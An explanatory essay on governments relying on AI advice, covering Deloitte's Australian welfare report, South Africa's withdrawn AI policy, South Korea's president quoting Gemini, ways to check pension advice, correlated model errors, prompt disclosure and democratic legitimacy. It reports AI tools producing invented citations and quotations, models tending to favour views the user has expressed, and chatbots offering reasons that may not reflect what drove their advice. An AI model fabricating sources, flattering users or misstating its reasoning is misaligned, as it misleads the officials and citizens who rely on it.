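In December 2024 Australia's employment department hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to penalise unemployed people who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025. On 22 August a journalist passed on a welfare academic's concerns about the report's references.

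Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations show that the report cited two works by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under a false title to support a point about software design, although a journalist said Carney was arguing against excessive conditions on benefits. Paoli (2025) reports that the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment.

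Deloitte explained what had happened in a letter that the Department of Finance released. Its staff had used a ChatGPT-based tool, with the client's consent, to analyse the system's code. Just before delivering the report, they had also used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the references. Deloitte's reviewers corrected some of the resulting errors but missed others.

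The employment department demanded the last instalment back, and CFO Dive reports that Deloitte refunded more than A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte (2025) apologised in October and accepted that its staff had not followed proper review procedures.

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) replaced the report with a corrected version on 26 September. Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true, since the findings came largely from examining code and rules, but if so, the invented works never supported them. Deloitte's chief risk officer directed the review behind that statement, so the review was not independent.

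A similar failure reached the cabinet in South Africa. Nozulela (2026) reports that ministers approved a draft national AI policy, which the government published for comment on 10 April 2026. Journalists then questioned some of its academic references. According to Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), the responsible minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft and said the most likely explanation was AI-generated citations that nobody had verified. A reader could have found these errors in an afternoon by looking up the references in a library catalogue.

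### A president quotes Gemini

On 21 October 2026, South Korean President Lee Jae Myung posted answers from Google's chatbot Gemini under the heading "I asked Gemini". He was defending his decision to have the heads of two agencies that investigate and prosecute crimes attend cabinet meetings. Critics feared for the agencies' independence, because the agencies might one day have to investigate the president or his ministers.

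*Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that Gemini's answer relied on the Government Organization Act, which places both agencies under the president's authority. Opposition politicians asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that suited them better. One told a parliamentary audit that Gemini had called regular attendance inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of obtaining "a biased answer through a biased question".

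A reporter then showed that even the same question could produce different answers. 김 (2026), in *이재명, '중수청장 국무회의 참석' 비난에 제미나이 답변으로 반박*, asked Gemini how to view the agency heads' attendance in light of the constitution and the Act. The first answer gave arguments on both sides. After a restart, the answer to the same question condemned attendance as a threat to the investigators' independence.

Lee's office said that he had "only checked facts on laws with the AI". Part of his post fits that description, since anyone can read in the Act that the president directs the heads of central agencies. But it does not follow that they should sit in on cabinet meetings, and earlier governments had by custom kept the heads of investigating bodies out. In his post, Lee did not separate the legal fact from the political judgement, and he dismissed the opposing case as sophistry.

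### Splitting up advice on the retirement age

Advice on pensions can also mix facts and judgements. Suppose a government asks a language model how to keep its pension fund solvent, and the model recommends raising the retirement age from 65 to 67. The answer contains four claims, and each needs a different check.

| Claim in the advice | Kind of claim | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| The fund paid out 4% more than it took in last year | about the present | trace the source |
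| In 2050 there will be two workers per pensioner, compared with three now | forecast | score forecasts made by the same method |
| The change will raise employment at ages 65 and 66 by 30 percentage points | causal | pilots, randomised trials and similar comparisons |
| This is fairer than cutting pensions or raising contributions | value judgement | public argument |

An official can check the claim about last year against the fund's accounts. The official should confirm that the source exists, that it supports the claim and that the figure is not misleading. For example, a 4% gap in a recession may close when people find work again.

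Statisticians can test the method behind the forecast for 2050 by applying it to the data available in 2010 and seeing how well it predicts today's population. This does not work well when a language model makes the forecast itself, because its training data probably include what happened after 2010. Officials would have to record the model's new forecasts and score them as the results come in. The number of pensioners in 2050 is easier to predict than the number of workers, because everyone who will be 65 or older by then is already at least 40, while the number of workers depends more on migration and the job market.

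If the pension age rose from 65 to 67, a builder who dies at 75 would lose two of ten years of pension, or 20%, while a lawyer who dies at 90 would lose two of twenty-five, or 8%. Statisticians can check how life expectancy differs between occupations, but it is a judgement about fairness whether the difference in losses is acceptable or whether higher contributions from young workers would be worse.

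Public debate can still improve such a judgement. Someone may point out a consequence that supporters of the reform missed, or suggest an alternative, such as an earlier pension for people who have worked for 45 years. If people still disagree, they need to vote.

The factual parts of the advice can also contain hidden value judgments. If the model compares only three options, it leaves out others, such as a tax on wealth. Whether the fund counts as "solvent" depends on how large a reserve it should hold.

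### Pilots and randomised policy trials

Experiments are most useful to a government for investigating the claim about employment. A pilot, which tries a policy on a small scale first, can reveal practical problems such as a confusing form. But if officials choose the most enthusiastic towns for the pilot, they cannot separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the towns' enthusiasm.

Assigning people or places by chance solves this problem, as it does in a drug trial. In 2017 and 2018 Finland paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, whether or not they found work. In the second year they worked about six days more than the comparison group, but a change to the benefit rules that year made the difference hard to interpret. In 1997 Mexico began a programme that paid poor families if their children attended school. Researchers assigned villages at random to join early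 or later, so the later villages could serve as a comparison group until they joined.

A trial has to be large enough to detect the effect. If a share *p* of people would work anyway and officials want to detect an increase of *d*, each group needs roughly

16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. With *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 0.05, that is 16 × 0.25 / 0.0025 = 1,600 people in each group.

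Few governments would randomly assign people to retire at 65 or 67, but a government could randomise milder measures, such as a bonus for working past 65, or compare people born just before and just after a cut-off date. In the 2000s, Austria raised its minimum age for early retirement in steps by date of birth. Stefan Staubli and Josef Zweimüller found that this increased employment by about 10 percentage points among the men affected and 11 among the women, and that many others claimed unemployment benefits instead. The Austrian workers were younger than 65, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it is a good reason to question the imaginary model's figure of 30 points.

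Small trials can also miss effects on people outside them. If older workers keep their jobs, there may be fewer openings for the young. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this kind of effect in a French programme that helped young graduates find work. They randomly varied the share of job seekers offered help across 235 local areas, and found that some of the gains came at the expense of those who were not offered it. A trial that compared individuals within each area would have overstated the programme's benefits.

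Even a good trial of a pension reform meant to last fifty years would cover only a few of them, and the country would have no second pension system for comparison.

### Asking several models

Officials without time for a trial may instead ask several models. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, a response to a journalist's questions about Lee, Bryson (2026) describes trying several independent models, preferably from different countries, when an answer isn't easy to find, much as one might ask people from several academic fields. Bryson also recommends naming sources so that others can check them.

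Comparing answers from different models is a good way to find disagreements. If two models give different figures for a pension fund's deficit, at least one is wrong and someone should check the accounts. When the models agree, the result is harder to interpret.

Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time and both are wrong 4% of the time. When they agree, they are therefore right in

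0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) = 94%

of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, agreement adds nothing and the figure stays at 80%. With a correlation of 0.7 between their errors, both are right 75.2% of the time and both wrong 15.2%. The figure is then 0.752/0.904, or 83%, so the second model has added only three points.

Language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covers more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and for more accurate models, which a government would probably choose. Some of this overlap may be less worrying, because accurate models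 may choose wrong answers that are nearly right.

Developers train their models on much of the same text, so an error that many websites repeat can appear in every model's answers. For example, if a common account of a country's pension rules is outdated, every model an official consults could repeat it.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests models on questions closer to what officials might ask. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but someone who doesn't already know the answer can't tell which model that is. Correlated errors may not fully explain why the vote did worse than the best model, since the vote also gave weaker models equal weight.

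When nearly all models agree on an answer that differs from the official one, the models are occasionally right. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions that all 37 models tested had apparently answered incorrectly. On seven of them, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and the study attributes some of this agreement to mistakes in the test. Such agreement is therefore a reason to recheck the official source, though it can't replace that source.

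An official can reword a question to test whether a language model's recommendation depends on the wording. For example, the official could ask for the best case for raising the retirement age, then for the best case against, and then for a recommendation without revealing what the government wants. Language models tend to favour views that the user has expressed, so a recommendation that changes with the wording deserves little weight. One that stays the same may still be wrong, since rewording does not remove an error in the training data. If every model produces the same answer, such as that raising the retirement age is fairer than raising contributions, this may only be because their developers trained them in similar ways.

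### Publishing prompts

If wording matters this much, the public needs to know what a minister asked. New Scientist magazine obtained the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. Min reports that Kyle had asked why British businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. *Why a journalist could obtain a minister’s ChatGPT prompts*, an article by Tom Felle reposted on johansen.se, argues that chatbot conversations about government work may be public records, just as WhatsApp messages between British ministers became evidence in the Covid-19 Inquiry.

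Sweden has a strong tradition of open records but no leading court decision on how it applies to AI. In September 2026 the government ordered an inquiry. Its terms of reference, Regeringen's *En analys av tillämpningen av offentlighetsprincipen vid myndigheters användning av artificiell intelligens* (2026), require an investigator to analyse how far material that AI tools generate or store counts as public documents. The investigator must report by 15 November 2027.

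A single published prompt can mislead, because a minister may have asked several times and published the best answer. If a model supports the minister's view 30% of the time, the chance of at least one favourable answer in five attempts is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%

A drug company could mislead in the same way by choosing its main outcome after seeing the results. The remedy is to keep a record of every conversation on the subject, including the date, the model version and any documents the minister supplied. If governments published all of these records, ministers might stop asking frank questions or switch to private phones. Releasing the records after a delay, as governments do with cabinet papers, would reduce that problem, but they would come out too late to affect the decision.

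### Review by political opponents

Political opponents have a strong motive to find what a government has overlooked. In South Korea, they showed within two days that Gemini could support either side. But each politician posted the answer that suited them, so the exchange showed how unreliable such answers were but did not help anyone decide about the cabinet meetings.

Opponents can do more if they receive the advice itself, with its sources and assumptions. In the pension example, they could look up the fund's accounts, ask statisticians about the forecast and cite the Austrian results. They are also likely to notice value judgements that the government shares with its AI adviser. Their scrutiny works less well when both sides benefit from the same mistake. If every party wants pensioners' votes, none may want to question an optimistic forecast.

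### "What makes you boss?"

The philosopher David Estlund argued in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that knowing best does not by itself give anyone the right to decide. His reply to an expert who claims power is "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Similarly, knowing that a patient needs an operation doesn't entitle a doctor to operate without consent. By this argument, an AI system would not gain the right to decide pension policy just because checks showed that it was better at it than any minister.

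Estlund thinks governments may force people to obey only on grounds that are acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Reasonable people disagree about who is wise enough to rule, so no expert can meet this condition merely by being wise. Estlund still thinks good results matter, and that democratic decisions have authority partly because fair democratic procedures tend to do better than chance.

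Kristersson's position shows how authority can come from a procedure. According to Riksdagen's *Ulf Kristersson (M) godkändes som statsminister* (2026), Sweden's parliament approved him as prime minister again on 30 November, with 127 members in favour, 158 against and 63 abstaining. Under Swedish rules, a candidate fails only if at least 175 members vote against. Members who voted against him can accept the outcome without thinking he was the best choice.

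The philosopher Jason Brennan applies Estlund's question to voters, who also exercise power over other people. He argues that citizens have a right not to be governed incompetently, much as defendants have a right to a competent jury. If an AI system could prevent thousands of people from falling into poverty, rejecting its decisions in favour of worse ones would need a good justification.

This objection is serious where people can measure competence. But competence in setting the retirement age would include weighing the builder's lost years against the young worker's contributions, and no track record can show who does this well. Reasonable people could accept the system's forecasts and still deny that it is an expert on fairness. Estlund's argument therefore seems strongest for the part of the advice that nobody can test.

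### Following the reasons

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) builds on Estlund's argument. "Algocracy" is his word for government that relies on algorithms. He argues that public decisions are legitimate only if citizens can take part in them and understand them, and that opaque systems make both harder. This can happen even when no law gives a computer any power. If parliament sets the retirement age at 67 because a model recommended it, a citizen who asks why parliament did not choose 66 may get no reason that they can dispute.

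Danaher considers whether people could resist such systems by keeping them out of public decisions, or accommodate them by making them easier to follow or helping people keep up. He doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value, since resistance would mean giving up better decisions and accommodation may not restore real understanding.

Danaher's condition for legitimacy is too strict if it requires each citizen to follow the details of a decision. Voters already depend on institutions they do not understand. Few people in Britain could explain how the Bank of England forecasts inflation, but its interest-rate decisions affect what people pay on their mortgages. By that standard, central banks and most government departments would lack legitimacy.

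People can hold the Bank of England to account without understanding its forecasts. Parliament passed the law that lets the Bank set interest rates and can repeal it. The government sets the inflation target, currently 2%. A committee of nine votes on interest rates, and the Bank publishes each member's vote and the minutes. Members serve fixed terms, and members of parliament question them in public. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the governor has to write an open letter explaining why. After inflation rose above 11% in 2022, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, to review its forecasting. He published his criticisms in 2024, including that the Bank's software was outdated.

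A commercial chatbot that a minister consults has few of these safeguards. No parliament sets its objectives, and its developer can change it between questions. The chatbot can produce reasons when asked, but they may not be what determined its advice. It has no career or reputation to lose, although its developer does. If the developer is a foreign company, a parliament may be unable to make it answer questions.

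A government could supply some of what is missing by contracting for a fixed version of a model, letting outsiders test it, keeping complete records and requiring a named official to take responsibility for each piece of advice. That official would have to be free to reject the advice and able to defend it without citing the model. For example, an official could defend a retirement age of 67 by pointing to the fund's accounts, the population forecasts and the Austrian results, and by explaining openly why the builder should bear part of the cost.
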